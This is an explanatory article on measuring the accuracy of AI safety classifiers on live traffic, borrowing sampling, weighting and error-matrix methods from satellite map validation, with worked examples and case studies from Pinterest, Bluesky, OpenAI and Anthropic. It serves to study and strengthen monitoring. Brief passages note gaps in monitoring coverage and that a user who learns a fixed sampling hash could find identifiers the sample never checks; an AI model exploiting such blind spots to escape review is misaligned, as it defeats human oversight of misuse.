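# Measuring the accuracy of AI safety classifiers on live traffic with the sampling methods of map validation

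## How maps are validated, and what carries over to safety classifiers

A safety classifier is a program that labels conversations, posts or images according to whether they break a policy, such as a ban on harassment or on help with building weapons. AI companies and online platforms run such classifiers on very large volumes of material. The classifiers flag some harmless material and miss some violations. Measuring how often this happens requires comparing their labels with careful human judgement, which no company can do for millions of conversations a week.

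Makers of satellite maps have worked on the same problem since the 1970s. Their classifiers label every patch of a country or continent, and nobody can visit every patch. So they draw a random sample of places, carefully determine what is there, and estimate from the sample how often the map is wrong and in which direction. They call this accuracy assessment or validation, and most of the procedure also works for safety classifiers.

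A hypothetical service handles 10 million conversations in one week. Its classifier flags 20,000 of them, scores another 180,000 just under its threshold (the near-miss stratum), and passes the other 9.8 million as clearly harmless. Reviewers label a random sample from each group. They find 300 violations in 400 flagged conversations, 30 in 600 near misses, and 2 in 4,000 conversations passed as harmless.

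### Why counting pixels gives the wrong area

A satellite image is a grid of pixels, each covering a square of ground, often 30 metres on a side. A classification algorithm learns from labelled examples and then gives every pixel a class, such as forest, cropland or water. Mappers warn against estimating a country's forest area by pixel counting, which means counting the forest pixels and multiplying by the area of one pixel.

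Every map contains errors, and they seldom cancel out. Forest pixels mapped as cropland are left out of the forest count (omission errors), and cropland pixels mapped as forest are added to it (commission errors). The counted area is therefore the true area plus the commissions minus the omissions. For example, a map that misses no forest but labels many pixels from other classes as forest will overstate the forest area (Tyukavina, Stehman and colleagues, 2025, *Land Cover and Change Map Accuracy Assessment and Area Estimation Good Practices*). For rare classes, however, maps often underestimate the area. Most global overview maps underestimate forest change, according to *Estimating Tree Cover Area and Change Using Sample-based Analysis*, a set of training slides from the University of Maryland's Global Land Analysis and Discovery Lab. Counting more pixels does not remove the bias, because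 the errors grow with the count.

Counting flags can misstate the amount of misuse, just as counting pixels on a map can misstate an area. The example classifier flagged 20,000 conversations, but the reviewers' sample implies about 28,900 violations, so a company that reported its flag count as the amount of misuse would understate it by 31%. Changes in the count from week to week can also mislead. As Wei, Zufall and Jia point out in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023), a rise in takedowns of hate speech can reflect more hate speech, more moderation or a change of policy, and nobody can tell which from the count alone.

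### From test objects to random samples

People have checked satellite maps for about as long as they have made them, though not always well. Stehman and Foody (2019), in *Key Issues in Rigorous Accuracy Assessment of Land Cover Products*, trace tables of mapping errors for crops back to 1970. In 1975 Bryan asked people with no experience of radar images to identify the land cover of 32 objects in Melbourne, Florida, and reported the share they got right. In 1980 Jensen and colleagues checked a wetland map in South Carolina along two lines they had not placed at random. Applying results like these to the rest of the map, beyond the 32 objects or the two lines, is a guess. By the early 1980s some mappers were drawing stratified random samples, and many treated 85% accuracy as the standard for an acceptable map.

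The present framework dates from Stehman and Czaplewski (1998), in *Design and Analysis for Thematic Map Accuracy Assessment*, who thought that the method had won wide acceptance before anyone had fully described its structure. They divided an assessment into three parts, and mappers still use the division:

- The sampling design fixes which units to check. It defines the unit, the sampling frame that gives access to the units (a list of them, or a boundary within which to find them) and the chance mechanism that picks them.
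- The response design fixes how a sampled unit gets its reference label, the careful label that serves as the standard, and what counts as agreement between that label and the map's.
- The analysis turns the labels into estimates of accuracy, using formulas that match the sampling design.

On the example service, these are the sampling of 400, 600 and 4,000 conversations, the reviewers' instructions, and the calculation afterwards. It is easy to use a calculation that doesn't match the sampling. Someone who treated the 5,000 reviewed conversations as one simple random sample would find 332 violations and put misuse at 6.6% of traffic, when the right figure is about 0.29%.

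### Design-based inference

Reading 5,000 conversations can support claims about 10,000,000 because of how the 5,000 are chosen. Each conversation has an inclusion probability, the chance that it enters the sample. On the example service, this was 400 in 20,000, or 1 in 50, for a flagged conversation, 1 in 300 for a near miss, and 1 in 2,450 for a conversation in the clearly harmless group. Each reviewed conversation therefore represents 50, 300 or 2,450 conversations in its group, which gives the estimate of 28,900 (300 × 50 + 30 × 300 + 2 × 2,450).

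Stehman and Czaplewski set two conditions for a probability sample. Every unit in the target population, meaning all the units the accuracy figure is supposed to describe, must have an inclusion probability above zero, and the assessor must know that probability for each unit selected. They advise planners who propose a non-standard design and cannot state the probabilities to discard the design.

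This kind of reasoning is called design-based inference. It treats the true status of each conversation and the classifier's verdict on it as fixed, and only the selection of the sample as random. The assessor therefore needs no theory of why the classifier errs. Even if the mistakes are concentrated in one language, one topic or one afternoon, the estimated number of violations is unbiased, meaning that its average over all the samples the design could have produced equals the true number. An estimate from a single sample can still be far off, and one based on 2 violations among 4,000 conversations depends heavily on chance. The alternative is model-based inference, which assumes that a statistical model generated the observations. It can work with data from a non-random sample, but its conclusions are only as good as the model.

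Tyukavina and colleagues advise against spacing sample points apart, as some mappers did because they worried that neighbouring pixels resemble each other. Design-based inference does not assume independent observations, so the resemblance creates no bias, while discarding points that lie too close together changes the inclusion probabilities in ways that may be impossible to work out. The same logic is important for measuring misuse, which tends to come in bursts of near-identical attempts. A reviewer who finds ten copies of one jailbreak prompt in a random sample should label all ten.

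This logic predates Stehman and Czaplewski, who took their definitions from textbooks on survey sampling and described the idea in 1998 without calling it design-based inference. Tyukavina and colleagues use that name and make the approach the core recommendation of their protocol for the Committee on Earth Observation Satellites (CEOS). The committee's working group on calibration and validation endorsed the protocol in November 2025. Tyukavina and colleagues want mapping projects to set aside at least 30% of the budget for accuracy assessment, and they regard a map without one as an untested hypothesis. Many global maps are still published without a rigorous assessment. *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* (2026), a set of guidelines for making maps with machine learning, rests on the same principle that validity comes from selecting the sample at random and does not depend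 on assumptions about a model.

### The error matrix and the measures that come from it

Mappers summarise an assessment in an error matrix, which machine-learning researchers call a confusion matrix. It tabulates the classifier's labels against the reference labels. For the example service, the matrix has two classes, and its cells hold estimates for the whole week, not the reviewers' raw counts.

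| | Reference label: violation | Reference label: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Not flagged | 13,900 | 9,966,100 | 9,980,000 |
| Total | 28,900 | 9,971,100 | 10,000,000 |

The usual measures of accuracy are ratios of these cells. The two fields have different names for these measures, and Tyukavina and colleagues give a table matching the two sets of names.

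| Measure | Definition | Mappers' name | Example service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of flagged conversations that are true violations | User's accuracy; its complement is commission error | 15,000 / 20,000 = 75% |
| Recall | Share of true violations that the classifier flagged | Producer's accuracy; its complement is omission error | 15,000 / 28,900 = 52% |
| False positive rate | Share of harmless conversations that the classifier flagged | 100% minus the producer's accuracy of the background class | 5,000 / 9,971,100 = 0.05% |
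| Prevalence | Share of all conversations that are violations | Proportion of area in the class | 28,900 / 10,000,000 = 0.29% |

Mappers call precision "user's accuracy" and recall "producer's accuracy", and these names help in remembering which is which. A user who walks to a spot marked as forest wants to know whether trees will be there, while the producer wants to know whether a forest that exists made it onto the map. On the service, the person who opens the flagged conversations sees the effects of precision, and the person who answers for undetected misuse worries about recall.

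Precision and the false positive rate are easy to confuse because both count the same 5,000 mistakes. These mistakes look negligible as a share of all harmless traffic (0.05%), but they make up one in four flags. A company that suspends accounts based on a flag should care about the second figure. Mappers make similar choices. Tyukavina and colleagues note that a map for sending police to stop illegal logging should keep false detections low, even if that means missing some clearings.

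Overall accuracy, the most familiar measure, is the share of all units with the right label. It is close to useless for rare classes. On the example service, a classifier that never flagged anything would be right about all 9,971,100 harmless conversations and so be 99.7% accurate, while the actual classifier, which catches half of the misuse, is 99.8% accurate.

Wei and colleagues found the same thing in real comments. They built a crude filter from ten keywords and ran it over 1.7 million comments from news sites, 5.9% of which were toxic. The filter caught a third of the toxic comments, and 58% of the comments it removed were toxic. Its accuracy was nearly 95%, compared with 94.1% for removing nothing. Their paper concerns the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, which requires platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation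 but doesn't define accuracy. They propose interpreting it as precision and recall.

High overall accuracy can also hide errors in maps of rare things. The map in *Tree crop mapping of South America reveals links to deforestation and conservation* (2026) has an overall accuracy of 99%, but only 82% of the area it marks as tree crops is actually tree crops. Tyukavina and colleagues describe a comparison of several global surface water maps, all with overall accuracies between 98% and 100%. On sample points from shorelines, river banks and other places where mistakes were likely, the maps scored between 74% and 89%, and the differences between them became visible only there.

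Two other summary figures are common. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and is 0.61 on the example service. It treats the two kinds of error as equally important, and a classifier with 52% precision and 75% recall would have the same score, so Tyukavina and colleagues want it reported only alongside precision and recall. The kappa coefficient adjusts overall accuracy for chance agreement. It was once standard for maps, but Tyukavina and colleagues now strongly discourage it, arguing that the correction is unnecessary and that kappa closely tracks overall accuracy.

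### What corresponds to what

| Satellite map | AI service |
|---|---|
| Pixel | Conversation |
| The mapped region in a given year | All conversations in a given week |
| Map class, such as forest loss | The classifier's flag |
| Legend that defines the classes | Policy that defines a violation |
| Rare deforestation | Rare misuse |
| Photo interpreter | Policy reviewer |
| Sharper image or field visit | Full conversation with its context |
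| Counting pixels | Counting flags |

Nobody appears to have explicitly proposed applying map validation methods to safety classifiers. The table here combines findings from the separate literatures on maps and content safety. The closest paper from the mapping side is *Regression coefficient estimation from remote sensing maps* (2024). It covers only maps, but discusses the mappers' method for correcting area estimates alongside prediction-powered inference, a recent statistical method for combining many machine predictions with a few trusted labels.

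Several groups that evaluate AI systems have arrived at much the same procedure as map validation. Wei and colleagues sort the posts that remain visible on a platform into bins by a classifier's score, draw a random sample from each bin and have people label it. They stress that a bad classifier makes this estimate less efficient but cannot bias it. Tyukavina and colleagues make the same point about using a map to plan its own assessment. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) uses a model's reported confidence only to divide its outputs into groups, and relies on random sampling within those groups for a valid result. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) validates a classifier that searches police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy and fetal harm, weighting each sampled case by the reciprocal of its inclusion probability. These studies are better evidence that the methods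 carry over than the analogy between maps and classifiers is, because they apply the same mathematics to text.

The analogy between maps and conversations is imperfect. A pixel has fixed boundaries, whereas a service could equally well sample single messages, conversations or whole accounts. (Stehman and Czaplewski found no consensus on the best unit for maps either.) Photo interpreters can often consult a sharper image than the one the algorithm classified, but a policy reviewer may have only the text that the classifier had. Mappers accept this when they have no choice, as with maps of the years before 2000, but only if the interpreter's method is more accurate than the algorithm's. The quality of reference labels for conversations may therefore have to come entirely from careful labeling.

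### Why a benchmark score cannot stand in for a sample of traffic

A benchmark is a fixed collection of labelled examples on which developers compare classifiers. A benchmark score can't support a design-based estimate of accuracy on this week's traffic, because this week's conversations had zero probability of being included in a collection finished last year. The score is still an attractive substitute because the benchmark is already labelled, whereas reviewers would have to label a fresh sample of traffic.

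Mappers make this mistake when they use reference sites that someone chose because they lay near a road or because aerial photographs existed. According to Stehman and Czaplewski, the assumption that such sites resemble the rest of the region "cannot be scientifically defended". They also warn that assessors tend to overestimate a map's accuracy when they keep to uniform areas and avoid the edges between classes. Safety test sets can likewise overstate a classifier's accuracy if they consist of attacks that testers wrote, conversations that users reported, or cases that earlier reviewers found easy to agree on. Easy cases correspond to the uniform areas of a map, and the near-miss stratum corresponds to the edges between classes.

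Even if the examples in a benchmark looked exactly like real conversations, the proportion of violations could still be wrong. Suppose the example classifier kept its recall of 52% and its false positive rate of 0.05% on a benchmark of 1,000 violations and 1,000 harmless conversations. It would flag about 519 violations and, on average, half a harmless conversation, for a precision of 99.9%. On live traffic its precision is 75%, because harmless conversations outnumber violations by 345 to 1. Stehman and Foody have a rule against this mismatch, which they call map relevance. If 3 to 5% of a region has changed, an error matrix in which half of the area has changed cannot be a valid description of the region.

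Overall precision also depends on how common each type of violation is. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, audited the default moderation of the social network Bluesky, which is part automated and part human. They judged 1,000 labelled posts, about 111 for each of nine labels, and agreed with the service on 83.7%. That figure gives the nine labels equal weight, but the service uses some far more often than others. It applied "porn" 7.4 million times in their data and "rude" 220,000 times. They agreed with every "porn" label they checked and about half of the "rude" ones. Weighting each label by how often the service used it raises precision to about 95%.

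To estimate recall on Bluesky's own traffic, which a benchmark cannot do, the same team drew 1,000 posts at random from the network's full public stream. They judged 27 of them unsafe. The service had labelled 6 of those 27, a recall of 22%. With so few unsafe posts, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 41%.

Singh and colleagues also searched for missed violations by retrieving 336 unlabelled image posts that closely resembled labelled ones. They found 36 unsafe posts that both the service and a rerun of its published rules had missed, 22 of which had scored fairly close to the threshold. These posts are useful for finding out why the system misses violations. But they were chosen for their resemblance to known violations, so no rate among them carries over to the stream. The 36 in 336, or 10.7%, is therefore not a lower bound on the loss of recall, although Singh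 and colleagues read it as one.

Tyukavina and colleagues accept a test set split off from the training data for choosing between models and tuning them, but generally not for assessing accuracy. It could be used to assess accuracy if the training data were a probability sample, but even then they advise against it. The training and test sets would contain the same labelling mistakes, so the model would learn them and its measured accuracy would be too high.

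Nobody seems to have published a comparison of safety classifiers' benchmark scores with their accuracy on live traffic, so how much the two differ is an open question. Some traffic may also be inaccessible, for instance because a customer's contract forbids human review. Stehman and Czaplewski, who faced the same problem with inaccessible land, recommend drawing a probability sample from the accessible part. The accuracy figure then applies only to that part.

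## Defining the population and drawing a sample without a list

An assessor has to define the target population before drawing a sample. On the example service, the population is every conversation in one week. That definition leaves several choices open, and each of them changes the result.

### Period, unit and blocked requests

Some conversations start in one week and continue into the next, or go on for months. If the assessor counts a conversation in every week it has a message, it will appear in more than one weekly total. Assigning it to the week of its first message avoids this, but reviewers must then either wait for the conversation to end or judge only the messages from that week. Either approach can work, as long as the classifier's verdict and the reviewers' label cover the same messages.

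The unit can be a message, a conversation, an account or a view. A single message is quick to label but often makes little sense alone. OpenAI's methodology for its Signals data on how people use ChatGPT is to classify single messages, with up to ten earlier ones as context. Conversations suit policies against misuse that builds up over several turns, and accounts suit estimates of how many people misuse the service.

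Reviewers may find it convenient to read units larger than those the classifier labels. Mappers do something similar when they sample blocks of pixels because one sharp image covers a whole block. Tyukavina and colleagues warn against giving each block a single label and comparing those labels, because the result would not apply to the pixel map that users receive. Likewise, if a classifier blocks single messages, reviewers can read whole conversations but should still label each message.

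Platforms on which many people see the same item often count views. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest, an image-sharing platform. The population for a given day is all content that received at least one view, and prevalence is the share of views that went to violating content. If 10 of 1,000 posts violate a policy and have 5 views each, while the other 990 have 50 views each, then 1% of posts are violations but only 0.1% of views went to them. The two rates can differ a lot in practice because views are spread very unevenly. In a random sample of YouTube videos, about 4% had 10,000 views or more, and these accounted for most of the viewing (Zuckerman, 2023, *How big is YouTube?*).

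Blocked requests matter even more for a safety classifier. Suppose the example service blocks all 20,000 flagged conversations and leaves them out of the population. The remaining 9,980,000 conversations contain 13,900 violations, so prevalence falls from 0.29% to 0.14%. The lower figure fairly measures how much misuse gets through, but recall can't be calculated on this population because it excludes every violation the classifier caught. Measuring recall requires including the blocked requests, which are attempts, so one person who rephrases a blocked request ten times may account for ten of them.

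Other exclusions can be harder to notice. OpenAI's Signals sample leaves out users with deactivated or banned accounts. An earlier study of ChatGPT use covered only consumer accounts and excluded minors and logged-out users, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*. These choices are reasonable for describing ordinary use, but dropping banned accounts would be a serious mistake when measuring misuse, since violations are probably most common in those accounts.

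### List frames and area frames

The assessor also needs a sampling frame, and Tyukavina and colleagues distinguish two kinds. A list frame lists every unit, such as all the pixels of a map, so a computer can pick entries at random. An area frame is a boundary, such as a country's border, within which the assessor can place random points. Mappers need an area frame to sample points, because a region contains infinitely many of them. They also use one when a list would be too expensive to make.

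For example, a mapper may want a sample of the actual crop fields on the ground. A list frame would require outlining every field in the country, which is the census that sampling is meant to avoid. Instead, the mapper drops random points on the country and outlines only the fields they hit. Each field's inclusion probability is proportional to its area, so a 10-hectare field is ten times as likely to be hit as a 1-hectare field. The mapper can correct for this in the analysis by measuring only the sampled fields.

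An AI service may already have a list frame, such as a database with one row per conversation. This works well if the list is complete and each conversation appears on it once. A bigger sample won't make up for conversations missing from the list. *You Get What You Sample* (2026) examines how best to sample websites to measure how common security problems are. Random samples from Tranco, a ranking of popular sites, quickly settled on the right figure for Tranco. But regardless of sample size, that figure was about 30% lower than the one for Common Crawl, a much broader collection of web pages. A company would make this kind of error if it sampled from the logs of its own app and applied the result to all its traffic, including requests that arrive through other companies' products.

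If there is no usable list, the assessor can treat the stream of traffic as an area frame. The week is the frame's boundary, and each message that arrives within it is a point the assessor can sample.

### Why random messages select long conversations

Picking random messages and reading the conversations around them favors long conversations, just as dropping random points on a map favors large fields. A conversation with 40 messages is ten times as likely to be selected as one with 4. This biases the result if long conversations differ from short ones, and they may well differ, since people may need many turns to get past a model's refusals.

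Suppose that 90% of conversations have 4 messages, and 0.1% of these conversations violate the policy. The other 10% have 40 messages, and 1% of them violate it. The true violation rate across conversations is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 1% = 0.19%. The table shows what a random sample of 76,000 messages would contain on average if we labeled the conversation each message came from.

| | Short conversations | Long conversations | Total |
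|---|---|---|---|
| Messages in the sample | 36,000 | 40,000 | 76,000 |
| Of these, from violating conversations | 36 | 400 | 436 |
| Weight (one over length) | 1/4 | 1/40 | |
| Weighted sample | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Weighted violations | 9 | 10 | 19 |

The unweighted rate is 436 / 76,000, or about 0.57%, which is three times too high. Long conversations make up a tenth of all conversations but more than half of the sampled messages. Weighting each hit by one over the length of its conversation cancels the extra chances long conversations had and gives 19 / 10,000 = 0.19%.

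The 0.57% figure correctly measures the share of all messages that belong to violating conversations. A company could legitimately report it, but should not call it the share of conversations that are violating.

The length used in the weight must count only the messages that could have been sampled. If a conversation has 60 messages but only 15 fall in the sampled week, its length is 15. If the assessor samples only users' messages, the model's replies do not count. A simpler solution is to draw the sample only from the first messages of conversations, so that each conversation has one chance of selection, but this requires software that can recognise a first message when it arrives. A similar bias affects accounts, because a random sample of conversations selects accounts in proportion to how many conversations they have.

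### Choosing units as they pass

Traffic arrives one piece at a time, and nobody knows the week's total until the week ends. Three methods can still produce a probability sample.

The simplest is a coin flip for each conversation, which engineers usually implement with a hash function. The function turns a conversation's identifier into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same identifier. The service scales this number to lie between 0 and 1. To sample 1 in 50 flagged conversations, it keeps those whose number is below 0.02. Every server reaches the same decision about a conversation without consulting the others. Each conversation also gets only one coin flip, however many messages it has, so there is no length bias. (Hashing the identifiers of messages would bring the bias back.)

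The hash should include a secret key that changes every week. With a fixed key, a hash of account identifiers would select the same accounts every time, and a user who worked out the rule might find identifiers that the sample never includes.

The main drawback of coin flips is that the sample size varies. With 20,000 flagged conversations and a 1 in 50 chance of selecting each one, the sample will average 400 conversations but usually contain between 360 and 440. Taking every fiftieth conversation fixes the size almost exactly. Mappers call this systematic sampling, and Tyukavina and colleagues note that it tends to be more precise than simple random sampling because it spreads the sample evenly. But systematic sampling has no unbiased estimator of the standard error. It can also perform badly if errors recur at the same interval as the sampling, although Tyukavina and colleagues expect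 this to be very rare.

Reservoir sampling gives a fixed sample size and equal chances without knowing the total in advance. Roughgarden and Valiant (2024), in *Sampling and Estimation*, present the version that Vitter published in 1985. For a sample of *k* conversations, it works as follows:

1. Put the first *k* conversations in the reservoir.
2. When conversation number *i* arrives, admit it with probability *k*/*i*.
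3. If it gets in, remove one of the *k* conversations in the reservoir, chosen at random, to make room.
4. When the week ends, the reservoir is the sample.

Early and late conversations are equally likely to be in the reservoir at any point. Early ones are more likely to enter but have to remain there for longer, and the two effects cancel exactly. The proof is by induction. Suppose that after *t* arrivals each conversation so far is in the reservoir with probability *k*/*t*, which is true when *t* = *k*. The next conversation enters with probability *k*/(*t* + 1), as required. If it enters, it displaces any particular member of the reservoir with probability 1/*k*. So each member's chance of displacement is *k*/(*t* + 1) × 1/*k* = 1/(*t* + 1), and its chance of remaining is *t*/(*t* + 1). An earlier conversation is therefore still in the reservoir with probability *k*/*t* × *t*/(*t* + 1)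 = *k*/(*t* + 1), the same as the new one.

On the example service, the first flagged conversation of the week always enters a reservoir of 400. Each of arrivals 401 to 20,000 could then replace it. The probability that none does is 400/401 × 401/402 × … × 19,999/20,000, which cancels to 400/20,000, or 1 in 50. The last flagged conversation of the week enters with that same probability, and no later arrival can replace it.

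### How Pinterest draws a weighted sample

Giving every unit an equal chance of selection is inefficient when some units matter more than others. In Pinterest's measure, a post with a million views affects prevalence far more than a post with three. Dobi and colleagues therefore use the third method, weighted reservoir sampling, which is more likely to select units with higher weights. Their system has run daily for over a year. For a typical policy, it selects between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day from a population that can contain tens of millions. A large language model then labels the selected items.

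Each item's weight is roughly its number of views multiplied by a risk score from Pinterest's existing safety models, so violations make up more of the sample. For each item, the system draws a random number *U* between 0 and 1 and computes a key, −log(*U*)/*w*, where *w* is the weight. It keeps the *m* items with the smallest keys, where *m* is the number it can label. Dobi and colleagues compare this to a race in which each item's key is its finishing time. Items with high weights tend to finish sooner, and the first *m* to finish form the sample. If two items both have *U* = 0.5 and have weights of 1 and 10, their keys are 0.69 and 0.069, so the second finishes first. The item with weight 1 can still finish first if its *U* is close enough to 1.

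The system only has to store the *m* smallest keys seen so far. The method also works across many servers. Each server keeps its own *m* smallest keys, and the *m* smallest of all these keys identify the sample for the whole company.

A weighted sample is useful only if the assessor can later recover the inclusion probabilities, so the system stores the largest key in the sample, which Dobi and colleagues call τ. An item with weight *w* then has an inclusion probability of approximately 1 − exp(−*w*τ). If τ is 0.001, an item with a weight of 10 had about a 1% chance of selection, and an item with a weight of 1,000 had about a 63% chance. A sampled item with 500 views and a 1% chance of selection represents 50,000 views. To estimate prevalence, the assessor adds up the views that the violating items in the sample represent and divides by the total number of views, which can also be estimated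 from the sample or taken directly from the logs.

Because the sample covers the whole platform, the same labels can also yield separate estimates for each country or for search results. The system stores how many of an item's views came from each country and from search results, and the analyst adds up only the relevant views.

The risk score affects an item's chance of selection, not its label. But a post with a score of zero would have a weight of zero and could never enter the sample, so the measurement could miss violations that the safety models score as harmless. A new post that has no score yet could also be left out. Pinterest therefore adds a small constant to every score and gives unscored content a substitute, such as the day's median score.

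### Counting the population without a list

To calculate recall, the assessor also needs to know how many conversations each of the three groups contains. One counter per group can supply these totals. When a conversation ends, the service looks up the classifier's score, adds one to the counter for that group and offers the conversation to the group's reservoir. Reservoir sampling needs the counter anyway, since it admits arrival number *i* with probability *k*/*i*. At the end of the week, the service has a count and a sample for each group, without needing a list of all 10 million conversations.

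The counter and the reservoir must cover the same conversations. If a network fault makes the service log some conversations twice, the count is too high and those conversations have two chances of selection. If a conversation's score rises as it goes on, it may be counted twice, first as clearly harmless and then as a near miss. Assigning each conversation to a group only after it ends prevents this.

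If there is no counter, the service can estimate the total from the sample. Suppose it kept each flagged conversation independently with a 1 in 50 chance and ended up with 412. The estimated number of flagged conversations is 412 × 50 = 20,600, with a standard error of about 5%. Estimating recall requires this total because recall combines groups that the service sampled at different rates. Precision can be estimated without it, as the share of violations among the sampled flags.

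Sometimes the data that reach the assessor are already a sample. OpenAI draws its Signals sample from a table that holds only a sample of ChatGPT messages, and the rate at which messages enter that table varies over time. OpenAI adjusts the weights to keep the sample consistently related to total message volume. In general, a message's overall chance of selection is the product of its chances at each stage. If a table contains 10% of Monday's messages and 5% of Saturday's, and the assessor then draws 1 in 100, a Monday message has a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection and a Saturday message 1 in 2,000. Ignoring the first stage would give Saturday half the weight it should have relative to Monday.

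### Traffic that reviewers cannot reach

A classifier often runs on more traffic than reviewers can read. The clearest case is zero data retention, an arrangement under which an AI company deletes a business customer's prompts and the model's responses as soon as it has processed them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduces a system that looks for misuse across many such interactions and reports only a limited signal, such as the category and severity of an alert. OpenAI's staff cannot see flagged content, except for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for manual review. OpenAI can count the other flags, but unless customers choose to share the content, its reviewers can't determine how many are correct or how much misuse the system missed.

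Anthropic keeps prompts and responses from its most capable models for at least 30 days by default. But eligible customers can temporarily use some of these models without retention, while real-time safety classifiers continue to run on all traffic, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. The planned replacement stores the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account. Its flags go straight to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*.

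Even retained data may be unavailable for random sampling. For business customers who previously had zero retention, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* states that by default no employee can read the stored conversations, and that human review needs a controlled path, "for example, when content is flagged". If only flagged conversations could be reviewed, unflagged ones would have an inclusion probability of zero, and reviewers could measure precision but not recall. Measuring recall would require a second path that gave approved reviewers a small random sample of unflagged conversations.

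Customers could also do the sampling themselves. A bank that stores its conversations could draw a random sample by the provider's rules, have its staff label it, and send the provider only the counts. The provider would not see the conversations, but it would have to trust the bank's staff to apply the policy as the provider's reviewers would.

Deleted content creates a less obvious gap, because its size depends on when the assessor draws the sample. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company erases conversations within 30 days of a consumer deleting them, but may keep flagged ones for up to two years. Flagged conversations therefore make up a growing share of what is left. Suppose the example service had such a policy, and an assessor sampled the week's traffic three months later. All 15,000 detected violations would still be there. If users had deleted 20% of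 the unflagged conversations, both harmless and violating, 11,120 of the 13,900 missed violations would remain, and recall would appear to be 57%, up from 52%. If people who misuse the service deleted more often than others, and had removed half of the missed violations, recall would appear to be 68%. Apparent recall would keep rising as users deleted more conversations. Drawing the sample as the traffic arrives avoids this, though reviewers must still label it before the retention period ends.

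None of these methods work for models that run where the provider can't observe them. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model on their own computers, and the developer has no log, stream or counter of that use.

### How outsiders can sample a platform

Researchers outside a company usually have no list and no access to the stream, but they can still draw a probability sample if every unit has a public address and they can search the addresses systematically. The best-known case is YouTube, where each video has an 11-character identifier. There are about 18 billion billion possible identifiers, and the site had half a billion videos in 2011, so a random guess would have found a video about once in 37 billion tries.

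Zhou, Li and colleagues (2011), in *Counting YouTube Videos via Random Prefix Sampling*, found that YouTube's search engine treated a hyphen in an identifier as a break between words. A search for four random characters in the right format therefore returned all the videos whose identifiers began with those characters followed by a hyphen. One query could check a huge number of possible identifiers.

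This also gave them an estimate of the total number of videos. If there are *N* videos and each has probability *p* of matching a random prefix, a query will find *Np* videos on average, so dividing the average number of hits by *p* gives an unbiased estimate of *N*. A prefix of five characters, including the hyphen, covers one in 64⁵ identifiers, or about one in 1.07 billion. The estimate of 502 million videos in May 2011 thus corresponds to 0.47 videos per prefix. (The search ignored capitalisation, so a query with four letters covered 16 prefixes at once, and *p* has to allow for that.)

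The random sample showed how misleading the usual methods were. Earlier researchers had collected videos by following YouTube's links from one video to related ones. This favours popular videos, much as sampling messages at random favours long conversations. In two such collections, 89% and 52% of videos had at least 1,000 views, compared with 14% in the random sample.

Zhou and colleagues compared their search with three existing collections of identifiers and found that it missed at most 0.3% of the videos it should have returned. The missing videos were very new, blocked, deleted or private. This small group matters to a researcher measuring how much harmful material people upload, because it includes the videos that YouTube had already blocked for violence or sexual content.

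A much larger gap is that the search can find only videos whose identifiers have a hyphen in fifth place, about one in 64. The others have no chance of selection, so applying the result to them relies on an assumption about how YouTube assigns identifiers. This is a small amount of model-based inference in a method that otherwise depends only on random selection. The assumption seems safe because Zhou and colleagues found every character about equally often in each position across 2 million identifiers, so a hyphen in fifth place should be unrelated to a video's content. Zuckerman's team later checked the method against a much slower one that tried random identifiers from the whole range, and the results were similar.

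In *TubeStats and TokStats*, Zheng, Keeney and colleagues (2026) still use prefix sampling to publish statistics about YouTube, and have developed a similar method for TikTok. Half of a TikTok identifier encodes the second in which someone posted the video. The researchers pick a random second and try tens of thousands of random values for the other half. Collecting a TikTok sample takes months, compared with hours for YouTube.

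TikTok's official option for random samples would be far easier for researchers to use, but its output doesn't qualify as a probability sample. Nobody outside TikTok knows how the option selects videos, so outside researchers can't state the inclusion probabilities. Zheng and colleagues cite an audit in which more than 55% of the videos it returned dated from Saturdays. *WhichTok?* (2026) reports a test in which a query with the option on stopped after 88 videos, while the same query with it off continued past 1,000.

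*TubeCensus* (2026) points out that guessing identifiers is expensive, cannot capture historical trends and is sensitive to changes in a platform's software. Zheng and colleagues report that YouTube now blocks automated queries more quickly, probably in part because AI companies collect its videos as training data, and that such changes interrupt their sampling.

None of this works for conversations with an AI model, which are normally private and have no public address to guess. Outsiders who want to measure a safety classifier's accuracy on such traffic need the company to draw the sample or let them draw it.

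### Why a gap narrows the claim

Weighting by inclusion probabilities can't make up for units whose probability is zero. No sampled unit represents them, however large the sample.

Suppose that 2 million of the example service's 10 million conversations come from customers with zero data retention, and that reviewers find a prevalence of 0.29% in a sample from the other 8 million. Prevalence in the whole population is then 0.23% if none of the 2 million conversations are violations and 20.2% if all of them are. Nothing in the sample rules out the upper limit, even though it is absurd. When violations are rare, even a modest gap in coverage makes the range of possible values too wide to be useful.

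Tyukavina and colleagues describe two alternatives to full coverage, though they consider neither as good. One is to restrict the claim to the accessible units, as Stehman and Czaplewski advised. The other is to use a statistical model, for example by assuming that misuse is as common in the hidden traffic as in the rest. It is hard to know whether such an assumption would overestimate or underestimate misuse. Large companies under contract may misuse an AI model less than anonymous users do, but Anthropic reports that some recent misuse involved stolen credentials belonging to business customers.

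The narrower claim is usually better. The example service could report a recall of 52% "for conversations that we retained" and state how many conversations and flags that figure leaves out. It can get both numbers from its counters because its classifier also runs on the traffic it doesn't retain.

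## Stratifying by the classifier's output and dividing the labelling budget

The simplest way to use 5,000 labels is to label a simple random sample of the week's traffic, in which every conversation is equally likely to be selected. On the example service, 0.289% of conversations are violations, so the sample would contain about 14 violations. It could easily contain 7 or 22 by chance, so the estimate for the week could be off by half in either direction. The sample would also contain only about 10 flagged conversations, too few to estimate the classifier's precision well.

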